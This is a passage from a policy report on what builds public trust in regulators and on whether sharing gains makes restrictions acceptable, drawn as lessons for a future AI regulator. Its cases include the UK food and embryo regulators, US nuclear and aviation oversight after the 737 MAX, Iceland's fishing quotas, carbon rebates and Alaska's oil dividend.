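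The Food Standards Agency took over food safety in April 2000. It works at arm's length from ministers and answers to Parliament through the health ministers. The official notes to the *Food Standards Act 1999* explain that the agency can publish its advice to ministers, who may reject it but would normally have to explain why. But the agency must first consider whether confidentiality, including commercial confidence, outweighs the public interest, and other laws can forbid publication. An AI agency would probably face this conflict between openness and confidentiality more often, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them.

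The Food Standards Agency also decided to make food policy in public. Its first chairman, John Krebs, wrote in *Science in Parliament* (2005) that every board meeting to discuss and decide food policy had been open, usually with 50 to 100 observers, and that another 1,800 people watched his last meeting online. He contrasted this with the older approach of "decide, announce and defend". The agency still invites people to watch its board meetings and publishes the board's agendas, papers and decisions (*FSA Board Meetings*, 2026).

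The agency has surveyed the public since its first year, but the questions and methods have changed several times.

| When | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Confidence in the agency's role in food safety | 50% |
| 2002 | The same | 60% |
| March 2010 | The same, in a different survey | 63% |
| May 2025 | Trust in the agency, in a monthly survey | 66% |
| May to August 2025 | Trust in the agency to do its job, among people who know something about it | 79% |

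None of these surveys shows how much people trusted the old ministry. A health minister told Parliament that the ministry had carried out no similar surveys before 2000, according to Hansard (2002). The nearest substitute is a MORI poll described in Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). In that poll, most people didn't trust the government to tell the truth about issues such as beef on the bone, yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate. So people's willingness to eat something is poor evidence that they trust its regulator.

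The rise from 50% to 60% in two years is less impressive than it looks, because most of it seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, not from people who had distrusted the agency. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) reports that the share who were not very confident barely changed, from 11% to 10%, while the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58% to 76%. Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* also reports that concern about BSE fell from 61% to 45% over the same period. The agency may have helped to calm people, but the worst of the crisis had also passed.

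The same audit found that, after two years of open meetings, only about a third of the public thought the agency's information was independent and unbiased. When asked whose views it reflected, 28% said the government's, 23% the food industry's and 19% consumers'. Even so, 60% were confident in the agency's work. People can evidently rely on a regulator without thinking it independent. This fits the suggestion by Aghion and colleagues that people may prefer a flawed regulator to none.

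Later figures need even more caution. Atkinson (2010) reported in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* that trust in the agency jumped from 44% to 50% in three months, and thought the likely reasons were the wording, order and response scale of the questions. The Food Standards Agency warns that its current main survey, *Food and You 2*, can't be compared with its earlier ones. The 79% in that survey (Food Standards Agency, 2026) excludes people who know nothing about the agency, which helps explain why the agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* gives a lower figure for about the same time.

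In the current survey, trust in the Food Standards Agency fell between late 2022 and mid-2023 and later recovered. The agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* notes that trust in government was also falling generally at the time. Working at arm's length from ministers apparently doesn't protect a regulator from the ministers' unpopularity. An AI agency might lose trust in the same way even if it made no bad decisions.

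Openness also didn't satisfy everyone. A 2005 review by Baroness Dean, commissioned by the agency, was generally very positive and found the agency open and independent. But Farmers Weekly's *Review slams FSA stance* reports that many of the people consulted, including natural allies, thought the agency's views on genetically modified and organic food ignored many consumers' concerns. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* describes a widespread loss of confidence in the agency's judgement and independence on these issues. Krebs's article mentions the review's praise but not this criticism. It's possible that the agency had the science right and its critics simply disliked the answer.

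Rothstein (2003), in *Precautionary bans or sacrificial lambs*, was more sceptical about the agency's efforts to involve outsiders. The stakeholder process he studied left out some important groups, and participants could interpret consumers' interests in very different ways. He concluded that wider participation doesn't by itself produce better or more democratic policy, though it may raise public confidence a little. The Belgian experiment on packaging rules suggested the same.

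Britain's food agency, which had a separate mandate, open meetings and the right to publish its advice, started with the confidence of about half the public and kept or increased it for 25 years. It is less clear that those features were the reason. Safe food also benefits everyone, and British consumers had no reason to think that a few founders were taking most of the gains.

### Nuclear power after the Atomic Energy Commission

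The Atomic Energy Commission had an even more awkward combination of duties than the British farm ministry. A 1954 law told it to continue making nuclear weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards of nuclear power. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says in a short history that these duties were in many respects incompatible, and that the old commission put its military and promotional work first, which gradually damaged its credibility and public confidence in its safety program. The successor has some reason to be hard on its predecessor, but it reports in another account that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation.

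Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. According to an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on 11 October, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the old agency's regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of its other work.

The polls don't show that the split restored trust. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, an article in the magazine Resources, reports that supporters of nuclear power once outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll. By October 1978, almost four years after the new regulator opened, the ratio was two to one. Support among people with an opinion had therefore fallen from 75% to about 67%. It might have fallen further without the split, but nobody can check that. The polls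 also asked about nuclear power rather than its regulator, and a person could trust the regulator completely and still prefer solar power.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An article in Resources reviewed more than 40 polls and found that the accident did not erode support for nuclear power, although most people criticised the way the authorities and the company had handled it. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator's work, probably because many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

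Researchers disagree about what happened to public opinion next. Physics and Society (2001) argues that Americans became ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that a vast majority turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl in 1986. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, 45% of Americans supported nuclear power in 1999, down 10 points from 1989, which implies about 55% support three years after Chernobyl. The two accounts probably rely on different questions. People may want existing reactors to keep running but oppose new ones, for example.

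The 1999 poll also found that 60% of people thought nuclear plants had become safer, even though support had dropped. So an industry can lose support while people think it is getting safer, and the reverse may also be possible. Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly divided on nuclear energy in March 2019, with 49% on each side. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm specialising in opinion about nuclear energy, found 77% in favour and 23% opposed. Nobody is counted as undecided, so the question may have pushed people to choose a side. Even if the wording explains part of the recovery, a reform from 1974 is unlikely to have caused it. Worries about climate change and electricity supply are more likely causes.

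This case suggests that separating an AI safety regulator from the officials who promote the AI industry may not be enough to earn the public's trust, because Americans may not notice or care much which department does what, particularly after an accident. There are still good reasons to separate them, since a combined agency gives its critics an obvious argument and may well make worse decisions.

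### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration went through a similar reform long before its worst recent scandal. Until 1996 it had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote that year, after a ValuJet crash in Florida, but the agency still depended heavily on Boeing, the largest American aircraft manufacturer.

The agency depended on manufacturers because certifying an aircraft takes a huge amount of specialist work. It had long let their employees do some of this work on the government's behalf. Hundreds of Boeing employees had this role while the company paid their salaries. Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate more, partly to save money and partly to help American manufacturers get their products approved quickly.

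The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, together killing 346 people. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Official inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. An international panel under Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, reported in October 2019 that the agency's staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the government. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the US transport secretary recommended improvements but thought that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

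The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the harshest report in September 2020. It accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and described cases in which managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees with delegated duties said they had felt undue pressure. The overruled experts are the best evidence of capture, since they show that managers sided with the company against the agency's own technical advice. But the committee also found that Boeing had concealed important information. A company doesn't need to deceive a regulator that will do whatever it wants, so the case seems to combine some capture with a good deal of ignorance.

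In December 2020 Congress changed the law but still let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new Boeing 737 MAX. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded many MAX 9s and limited Boeing's production. It began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again in September 2025.

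Pollsters mostly asked about flying or the aircraft, so it is hard to say what happened to trust in the regulator after the crashes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 57% of Americans said, after reading about the MAX's safety problems, that they were unlikely to fly on one. Yet in an AP-NORC poll in January 2024, weeks after the blowout, 71% thought air travel was very or somewhat safe. That fell to 64% a year later, after a collision over Washington that didn't involve Boeing. Ticket sales aren't much help either, because passengers often don't know which aircraft they will fly on when they book.

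Other countries' regulators provide a better measure of trust in the agency, because they were experts who understood its procedures. They had traditionally accepted American certification with few checks of their own, but after the second crash they stopped relying on it for a time. China grounded the MAX within a day and the European Union followed, while the United States waited until 13 March, three days after the accident. The European regulator then insisted on its own examination before letting the MAX fly again, and took about two months longer than the Americans to approve it.

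Of the four cases, the aircraft case most resembles AI. In both, a few companies know far more than the government about the product, and the regulator may have to rely on their staff, tests or data. Boeing's shareholders had also done very well, since the company spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Critics linked the buybacks to cost-cutting and pressure to finish the MAX quickly. The buybacks plausibly made people angrier with the regulator as well as with Boeing, but no poll tested this.

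### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. No law covered research on human embryos outside the body, so doctors and scientists largely set their own rules. In 1984, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that a statutory authority should license the work. It also proposed that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, roughly when the first trace of the future spine appears. The committee admitted that other limits were arguable, but it wanted a precise one, partly "to allay public anxiety".

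In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Two professional bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. The share of voting MPs who favoured research rose from about 22% to 65% in five years, although far more MPs voted the second time.

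The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority opened in 1991. By law, doctors and scientists in the field hold at least a third of the ordinary seats but never a majority, and they can't serve as chair or deputy chair. Clinics and laboratories need a licence and must accept inspections. Keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The authority can't relax the limit, because Parliament wrote it into law.

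A fixed limit, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, could help with trust in a way that good judgement can't, because outsiders only have to know that research is never allowed after day 14. They don't have to believe that the regulator weighed a difficult case properly. Researchers also can't wear the regulator down by asking for one reasonable exception after another. An equivalent for AI might be a list of capabilities that no company may release, although it would be much harder to find a line as clear as 14 days.

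Parliament's change of mind came before the authority existed, so the authority can't have caused it. The promise of strict licensing may have reassured MPs, but scientists and patients had also campaigned hard. In a history of the debate, the sociologist Michael Mulkay gave much of the credit to this campaign. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid serious inherited disease, so MPs who had worried about embryo research could now see who might benefit from it.

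There is less evidence about the public. In a 2017 YouGov poll for the BBC, 48% of people wanted to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research to as much as 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it, 10% wanted to ban the research entirely, and the rest didn't know. So most people with an opinion accepted embryo research after a quarter of a century of regulation, but YouGov didn't ask whether they trusted the authority or had heard of it.

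For its first 25 years, the 14-day rule also required scientists to give up very little, because they couldn't yet keep human embryos alive in the laboratory that long. It began to matter only in 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days. Pressure to relax it soon followed, and in November 2024 the authority itself recommended a 28-day limit. A rule that stops AI companies from doing something profitable next month would be hardest to maintain at the start.

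The authority has had many critics. In 2005 a parliamentary committee wanted to replace it and leave more of the ethical decisions to Parliament, although the committee was so divided that several members disowned the report. In 2010 the government planned to abolish the authority, but it dropped the plan in 2013. Some patients complain that clinics sell them expensive extra treatments backed by little evidence, which the authority has limited power to prevent. As Skitka's work on moral conviction would predict, people who believe that an embryo has the same rights as a child have never accepted the system, however carefully the authority runs it.

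Most IVF treatment in Britain is private, so some clinic owners profit from it. But patients also benefit when they have a baby, and many people will have a friend or relative who had treatment. AI products may be just as useful, but people are unlikely to feel the same loyalty to a tool that helps them write emails faster.

### When capture is the wrong diagnosis

Critics have accused all four of these regulators, or their predecessors, of being too close to those they regulated. *Regulatory capture*, as defined earlier, is a stronger accusation, and two studies suggest that people make it too readily.

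In *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, Heims and Moxon (2024) examined how the British drug regulator handled Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. About 400,000 people in Britain had taken it. Politicians and journalists quickly blamed regulatory capture. Heims and Moxon tested this explanation by tracing 13 regulatory decisions through official documents, press coverage and court records. They argue that even a clear opportunity for influence doesn't prove capture, because researchers have to show each step by which the influence changed the decision.

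The first of the three routes they looked for was personal gain. Michael Langman, a member of the regulator's expert committee, was also running a Vioxx trial funded by Merck. He left the room when the committee discussed licensing the drug. In 2001 the chair asked him to stay while it discussed new safety concerns, though he took no part in the decision. The committee still agreed on stricter warnings at that meeting.

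Merck could also have captured the regulator by overloading it with information. It supplied 270 volumes of studies, but companies have to supply a lot of data to get a drug approved, so there would be many documents with or without capture. Officials asked the company for more information and later used independent studies to justify stronger warnings. For each piece of evidence, Heims and Moxon ask whether capture would have to produce it and whether something more innocent could have.

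The third possibility was that officials and company scientists thought alike. Both trusted clinical trials more than studies that observed patients in ordinary life, and the regulator questioned observational studies less vigorously when they supported Merck's explanation. Heims and Moxon don't think this amounts to much capture, because doctors everywhere prefer clinical trials and the regulator did act on independent evidence. The uneven questioning is arguably more troubling than they suggest. They also had no full transcripts and couldn't know what people said in private, so they can't rule out more capture than they found.

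Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry intended to shift policy before they call something regulatory capture. Heims and Moxon think capture can also happen unintentionally, through shared ideas and social ties. Their view probably suits AI better. If a regulator's experts studied with the developers and used to work for them, they may share the developers' assumptions about which risks are serious, even if no developer tries to influence them.

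Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, looked at 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and asked interest groups that had tried to influence them whether the process had been captured. All the groups received the same definition of capture, but groups involved in the same rule gave different answers, and those that hadn't achieved their goals were more likely to allege capture.

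This resembles the Swedish experiments, in which people who lost thought worse of the procedure. But losing groups can still be right. If an industry really had captured a rule, its opponents would lose and would have good reason to complain, which would produce the same correlation. Yackee's result therefore shows that an accusation of capture is weak evidence on its own, not that it is false. Ordinary people might also judge differently from these organised groups, which had something at stake and may have had a strategic reason to discredit a rule.

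An AI regulator should expect such accusations both from safety groups that fail to stop a model, who may say that the company controls the regulator, and from companies whose models it blocks, who may say that their rivals do. Being fair won't prevent these accusations, but the regulator can keep records that let outsiders check them. Heims and Moxon could clear up much of the suspicion about Langman only because the committee had recorded when he left the room. Some of the documents they needed became available only through freedom of information requests, almost two decades after the decisions.

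### Features and evidence compared

No single feature clearly separates the trusted regulators from the others. Both the food agency and the nuclear regulator meet in public, and Congress ended the aviation agency's promotional duty more than 20 years before the MAX crashes. The food and embryo regulators don't rely on industry employees to certify products, which may be an important difference from aviation. But they also oversee things whose benefits most people can see in their own lives, and four cases are too few to tell which difference matters more.

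In the table, "weak" means that the measure isn't about the regulator itself or that no comparable figure exists from before the reform. Every case is weak for at least one of these reasons.

| | Food Standards Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal Aviation Administration | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from promotion of the industry | Yes, from 2000 | Yes, from 1975 | Yes in law, from 1996 | Yes, from 1991 |
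| Policy meetings in public | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No board; one administrator decides | Yes |
| Industry or professional role | Consulted; independent board | Consulted; full-time commissioners | Manufacturers' employees do some certification | At least a third of ordinary members, never a majority |
| Fixed limit that only the legislature can change | No | No | No | Yes, 14 days |
| Trust or acceptance before | Most people distrusted the government on food safety in 1999 (weak) | Three to one in favour of nuclear power (weak) | Foreign regulators relied on its certificates (weak) | 22% of voting MPs favoured research in 1985 (weak) |
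| Trust or acceptance after | Confidence rose from 50% to 60% in two years | Two to one in favour by 1978 (weak) | 71% thought flying safe in 2024 (weak) | Only 10% wanted a ban on research in 2017 (weak) |
| Main rival explanation | Fear of BSE faded | Accidents and energy needs changed opinion | Flying remained very safe overall | Patients benefited and scientists campaigned |
| Evidence that the reform raised public trust | Some, but weak | None | None | Weak |

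## Whether sharing the gains made restrictions acceptable

If people resent a few owners taking most of the gains, a government could share those gains with everyone. Most Americans like this idea for AI when pollsters suggest it, but the best-known schemes offer little evidence that liking a payment leads people to accept a restriction. Canada and Switzerland taxed carbon and returned much of the money to households. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. Iceland is the closest parallel to AI because it limits how much its boats may catch to protect fish stocks, and a few companies have grown rich from the right to fish. However, it has never paid any of those gains directly to its citizens.

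### How catch limits made some Icelanders rich

Iceland introduced its quota system in 1984 after years of overfishing, as Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* recounts. Each year the government sets a total catch for each of the main species, and every quota holder has a fixed percentage of that total. A company with 2% of the cod quota may catch 4,000 tonnes when the total is 200,000 tonnes, and 3,000 tonnes when it is 150,000. Holders have a reason to want healthy stocks, because a larger total makes their percentage worth more.

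The government gave out the first quotas free, mainly to owners of boats that had fished in the early 1980s. A 1990 law made the shares indefinite and easy to trade, while declaring that the fish belonged to the whole nation. But the limit had made fishing rights scarce and therefore valuable, and holders could sell or lease them and keep the money. In the 2025–26 fishing year, the five largest of 377 companies held about 35% of the total quota.

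An AI regulator could create the same problem. Suppose it licensed only five developers to train the most powerful models because it couldn't supervise more. Each licence would be worth a great deal, and if the companies could keep their licences indefinitely or sell them, the safety rule would make a few people rich.

### Two fishermen and the United Nations

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson were fishermen whose boat came with some harvest rights for one season but no permanent share of the quota, according to the UN's account of their case, abridged in ICSF (2008). They had to lease quota from people who owned it. In 2001 they told the government that they would fish without enough quota, and then did so. InforMEA's *Fagrimuli case* describes how Iceland's Supreme Court convicted them, rejecting their argument that the quota rules violated the constitution's guarantee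 of equality.

They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. In October 2007 a majority of the Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. The majority accepted that protecting fish was a legitimate aim and that favouring existing fishermen might have been reasonable as a temporary measure, but objected that the 1990 law had turned this temporary advantage into something like private property. Holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices instead of returning them to the state, and Iceland hadn't shown that protecting fish required this. Several members dissented, and IPS reported that some Icelanders doubted the decision because its reasoning was thin.

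The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2008) records that the Committee recommended compensating the two men and reviewing the fisheries system. The Committee can't enforce its decisions, and Iceland declined to pay. But in 2009 the government opened a summer fishery in which small boats could fish without owning quota, up to an overall limit. This shared access to the fish. A higher fee would have shared only money, so it wouldn't have helped Haraldsson and Sveinsson, who wanted to fish.

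The two men objected to how the state had allocated the quotas, but they protested by catching fish they had no right to catch. So a complaint about who gains can lead people to break the protective limit. A small developer who thinks an AI regulator favours large companies might evade its safety tests, even if they agree that someone should test AI models.

### Did Icelanders reject the limits or the allocation?

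In a July 2021 poll described in FiskerForum's *Quota system seen as threat to democracy*, only 14% of Icelanders were satisfied with the quota system, and 64% thought its current form threatened democracy. A group that campaigns for more democracy commissioned the poll, which may have influenced its wording. Among voters for each of the two largest parties, about two-thirds didn't see a threat, according to Undercurrent News' *Majority of Icelanders want change to fishing quota system* (2021).

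A government survey by Þórólfsson (2023), in *Auðlindin okkar* ("Our Resource"), also found widespread discontent. Iceland Monitor's *Think the fishing industry is corrupt* (2023) reports that most people were dissatisfied with the system, considered the industry corrupt and thought it created value for too few. Yet most people put fisheries at the bottom of their list of areas that needed reform. Quotas have lasted four decades even though few people say they are happy with them, but people who don't organise against a rule accept it only in a weak sense.

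People dissatisfied with "the system" could dislike the catch limits, how the catch is allocated, or both. Most of the evidence suggests they dislike the allocation, because the usual complaint is about who benefits. In Iceland's advisory referendum in 2012, about 83% of those who answered the question wanted the constitution to declare natural resources national property unless they were already privately owned. That would change who owns the fish without loosening the catch limits. Only about half of the electorate voted, so the result may exaggerate how much Icelanders cared.

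Some Icelanders doubt the catch limits themselves. Iceland's food ministry, Matvælaráðuneytið, recorded comments from public meetings around the country, including one participant's complaint that the cod stock hadn't grown after years of quotas. Allocating quotas more fairly wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the quotas are pointless.

### Iceland's fishing fee

Since 2004 Iceland has charged quota holders a fee for using a public resource. Under a 2018 law the fee is 33% of the calculated profit from fishing, so it depends heavily on how the government values the catch. Many large companies own both boats and processing plants, so they sell fish to themselves. Suppose a catch costs 60 million krónur to land and would fetch 100 million on the open market. The fee should be 33% of 40 million, or 13.2 million. If the company's plant pays its own boat only 80 million, the boat's profit is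 20 million and the fee is halved. The company loses nothing by this, because the plant makes the other 20 million in profit.

A 2025 law addressed this by having the government value the main species at outside prices, taken from the Norwegian fisheries agency and Icelandic fish markets (Baird Maritime). Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025) reports that ministers had changed the bill after a public consultation, partly by raising the exemptions to protect small operators. The opposition still fought it for about 160 hours, the longest debate in the parliament's history, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*. The Speaker then used a procedural rule to cut the debate short (Quentin, 2025). The law took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Stjórnartíðindi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald,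 nr. 145/2018 (aflaverðmæti í reiknistofni)* (2025).

The public was less divided than the parliament. The polling company Maskína questioned 1,765 people that spring for *Auglýsingar SFS og breytingar á veiðigjöldum* (2025). Among those who gave an opinion on the bill, 69% supported it and 18% opposed it. Nearly a quarter gave no opinion, so supporters made up about 53% of the whole sample. Even in East Iceland, where fishing matters a lot, 52% were in favour and 33% against, though only 61 people there answered. Supporters of the centre-right Independence Party were the exception, opposing the bill by 62% to 18%. The industry had run advertisements against the bill, and 66% of those who had seen them and gave an opinion thought they were bad.

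Icelanders had felt this way for years. In a telephone poll described by ICSF, around 70% of respondents opposed an earlier government's plan to cut the fee.

This shows that people wanted a larger share of the gains, but not that getting a share made them happier with the quotas. Iceland had been charging fees for years by 2021, when only 14% were satisfied. Perhaps the fee was too small, or people didn't notice it because the money goes into the public budget and no household receives a separate payment. We also can't know how unpopular the quotas would have been without the fee. Now that the fee has changed, asking the 2021 questions again would be a cheap and useful test.

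### How a carbon rebate can leave most people better off

Carbon taxes make fuel more expensive so that people burn less of it. They are unpopular, and many economists have suggested dividing the revenue equally and paying it back to everyone. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, asked French people about a tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide that would give each adult €110 a year. For a household with A adults that causes T tonnes of emissions from its fuel, the yearly gain or loss in euros is:

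110A − 50T

So a couple gains if their fuel causes less than 4.4 tonnes. The table shows five imaginary couples whose payments add up to the revenue.

| Couple | Tonnes | Tax paid | Rebate | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | €100 | €220 | +€120 |
| 2 | 3.0 | €150 | €220 | +€70 |
| 3 | 3.5 | €175 | €220 | +€45 |
| 4 | 4.0 | €200 | €220 | +€20 |
| 5 | 9.5 | €475 | €220 | −€255 |

Four of the five couples come out ahead because the heaviest user pulls the average up. All five still have a reason to save fuel, since the rebate stays the same however much they burn. However, the fifth couple loses more than twice as much as any other couple gains. If they live in the country and have no bus service, they may feel that the tax punishes them for where they live, and become determined opponents of a policy that benefits most people.

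### Rebates that people didn't notice

In a 2022 study, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues examined the only two countries that had such rebates. Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. According to an official estimate, 80% of households there would receive more in rebates than they paid in carbon taxes. The researchers interviewed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the rebates arrived.

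The rebates made little visible difference. In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32%. Party loyalty mattered far more. At the end of the study, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives.

One problem was that the government paid the rebate as a credit on the annual tax return. Soon after the payments, only 55% of people in Ontario knew they had received one, compared with 75% in Saskatchewan. On average, people in Ontario estimated their household's rebate at $149 when it was $217, and people in Saskatchewan estimated theirs at $268 when it was $444.

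Ignorance of the rebate wasn't the only obstacle to support. In an experiment, a random half of 605 people in the two provinces saw a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked on it. This didn't measurably increase support, though the margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Seeing the true figure also made people, mainly Conservatives, less likely to believe that the rebate covered their costs, perhaps because it reminded them of the tax.

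Switzerland has taxed heating fuels and returned part of the revenue since 2008. Everyone gets the same amount as a discount on health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 people more than ten years after the tax began, 85% didn't know about the discount. Researchers asked a random half of the respondents to fetch their insurance forms and look for it, then showed everyone in that half an example. This raised support for the existing tax by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but had no significant effect on support for raising the tax, even by a small amount.

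So noticing a rebate can make people slightly happier with a burden they already bear without making them willing to accept more. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate. An AI regulator would need people to accept a new burden each time it added a restriction, which is harder than getting them to tolerate an existing one.

### Rebates that people didn't believe in

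The French government had been raising its carbon tax since 2014, using most of the revenue for its general budget and giving households no rebate. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests began blocking roundabouts and marching in protest, and the government then abandoned its planned increases.

Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people a few months later. Only 10% approved of the tax with the €110 dividend, and 70% rejected it. The researchers estimated that 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents expected to. Most respondents also doubted the other arguments for the policy. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre report that 20% thought it would benefit poorer households and 17% thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

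The researchers then gave some respondents a personal estimate of whether they would gain or lose, and told them that such estimates were right five times out of six. Of those who would gain but had expected to lose, only 12% changed their minds. People more readily believed an estimate that they would lose. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning people who already disliked the tax looked for reasons to keep disliking it.

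The public may have been more sensible than this suggests. The government had kept the money from earlier tax increases, and the survey question described the new plan as one "the government" was studying. A driver could trust the researchers' calculations and still expect the government to cut the dividend in the next budget. The published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), lists distrust and uncertainty as possible explanations alongside motivated reasoning.

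Douenne and Fabre also estimated what would happen if people did believe. They offered versions of the dividend that went only to people below a certain income, and varied the cut-off at random. Someone at the 35th percentile of income, for example, might see a plan for the poorest 40%, which included them, or for the poorest 30%, which didn't. Comparing such people showed that being convinced of a financial gain made a person about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the plan. Being convinced that the tax would cut emissions had an effect of about 40 points. (The researchers counted people as accepting a plan if they didn't reject it, so these figures include the undecided.)

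These effects are very large, but they apply to the few people whose beliefs the survey changed, who were probably the least hostile to begin with. The earlier working paper estimated that approval could reach 90% if everyone held accurate beliefs, but that estimate goes well beyond the survey data.

The result on emissions may matter more to an AI regulator than the result on money, because a payment can't easily make up for a restriction that people think achieves nothing. The emissions result also fits the meta-analysis of climate policies by Bergquist and colleagues.

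### The end of Canada's consumer charge

Canada later made its rebate more visible by paying it through quarterly bank deposits or cheques, but in March 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, scrapped the charge on consumers as one of his first acts. blogTO's *What you need to do to get your final Canadian carbon tax rebate* (2025) quotes his explanation that the tax was "too divisive when we should be pulling together".

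Canada's consumer carbon charge stopped on 1 April 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025), the last quarterly rebate for a family of four ranged from $220 in Nova Scotia to $456 in Alberta, with a supplement for most rural residents. CTV News' *Final carbon tax rebate payments being sent out starting today* (2025) reported that the payments began on 22 April, three weeks after the charge ended.

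Visible rebates may still have helped, since the charge survived two federal elections and might have ended sooner without them. Other factors may have weakened support. The charge rose every year while inflation raised other prices. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces and annoyed people who heated with gas. The parliamentary budget watchdog estimated that many households would lose once wider economic effects were counted, and later admitted that its figures had wrongly included the effects of carbon pricing on industry. If experts disagree about whether most people gain, sceptical voters have little reason to believe the government when it says they do.

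Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters and announced plans to strengthen it. This fits the earlier suggestion that the public may accept restrictions on firms more readily than restrictions on users. However, the decision reflected a politician's judgment of what the public would tolerate, and companies can pass some of the cost on to customers, who don't see it on a receipt.

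### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's dividend, the most popular scheme for sharing gains, also grew out of experience with fishing. According to Goldsmith (2010), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, Jay Hammond, the governor who created it, was a commercial fisherman who had seen most of the benefits of a public resource go to people from outside the state. He feared the same would happen with oil. Part of an earlier oil windfall had gone to local governments, which helped lower taxes, but voters had little to show for it and many felt the state had wasted the money.

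In 1976 Alaskans set up the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and invests them in shares, property and other assets. Since 1982 the state has paid an equal dividend each year to nearly every resident, including children. Under the traditional formula, the state divides half of the fund's average earnings over five years among everyone eligible. With average earnings of $2.4 billion and 600,000 recipients, each person would get $2,000.

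Goldsmith calls Alaska's dividend the most popular programme of the state government. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Alaska Special Election Statement in Support* (1999) promised that dividends would dip to $1,300 in 2002 and then grow again. Voters rejected the proposal by about five to one.

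Support for the dividend also grew over time. Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes* compares two surveys in which Alaskans chose between losing the dividend and paying taxes. In 1984, 71% would have given up the dividend, but by 2017 only 36% would. Many people in 1984 didn't expect the payments to last, so they had less to give up. Studies that follow people for only a year or two, like the Canadian one, could miss such a slow change.

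The 2017 survey of 1,004 voters shows why people liked the dividend. BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for permanent fund dividend amid continued legal controversy* (2017) reports that 84% agreed that Alaskans were entitled to an equal share as owners of the fund, and 40% said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. The organisation that paid for the survey supports research on basic income, so it had an interest in the result, but the 1999 vote is consistent with it.

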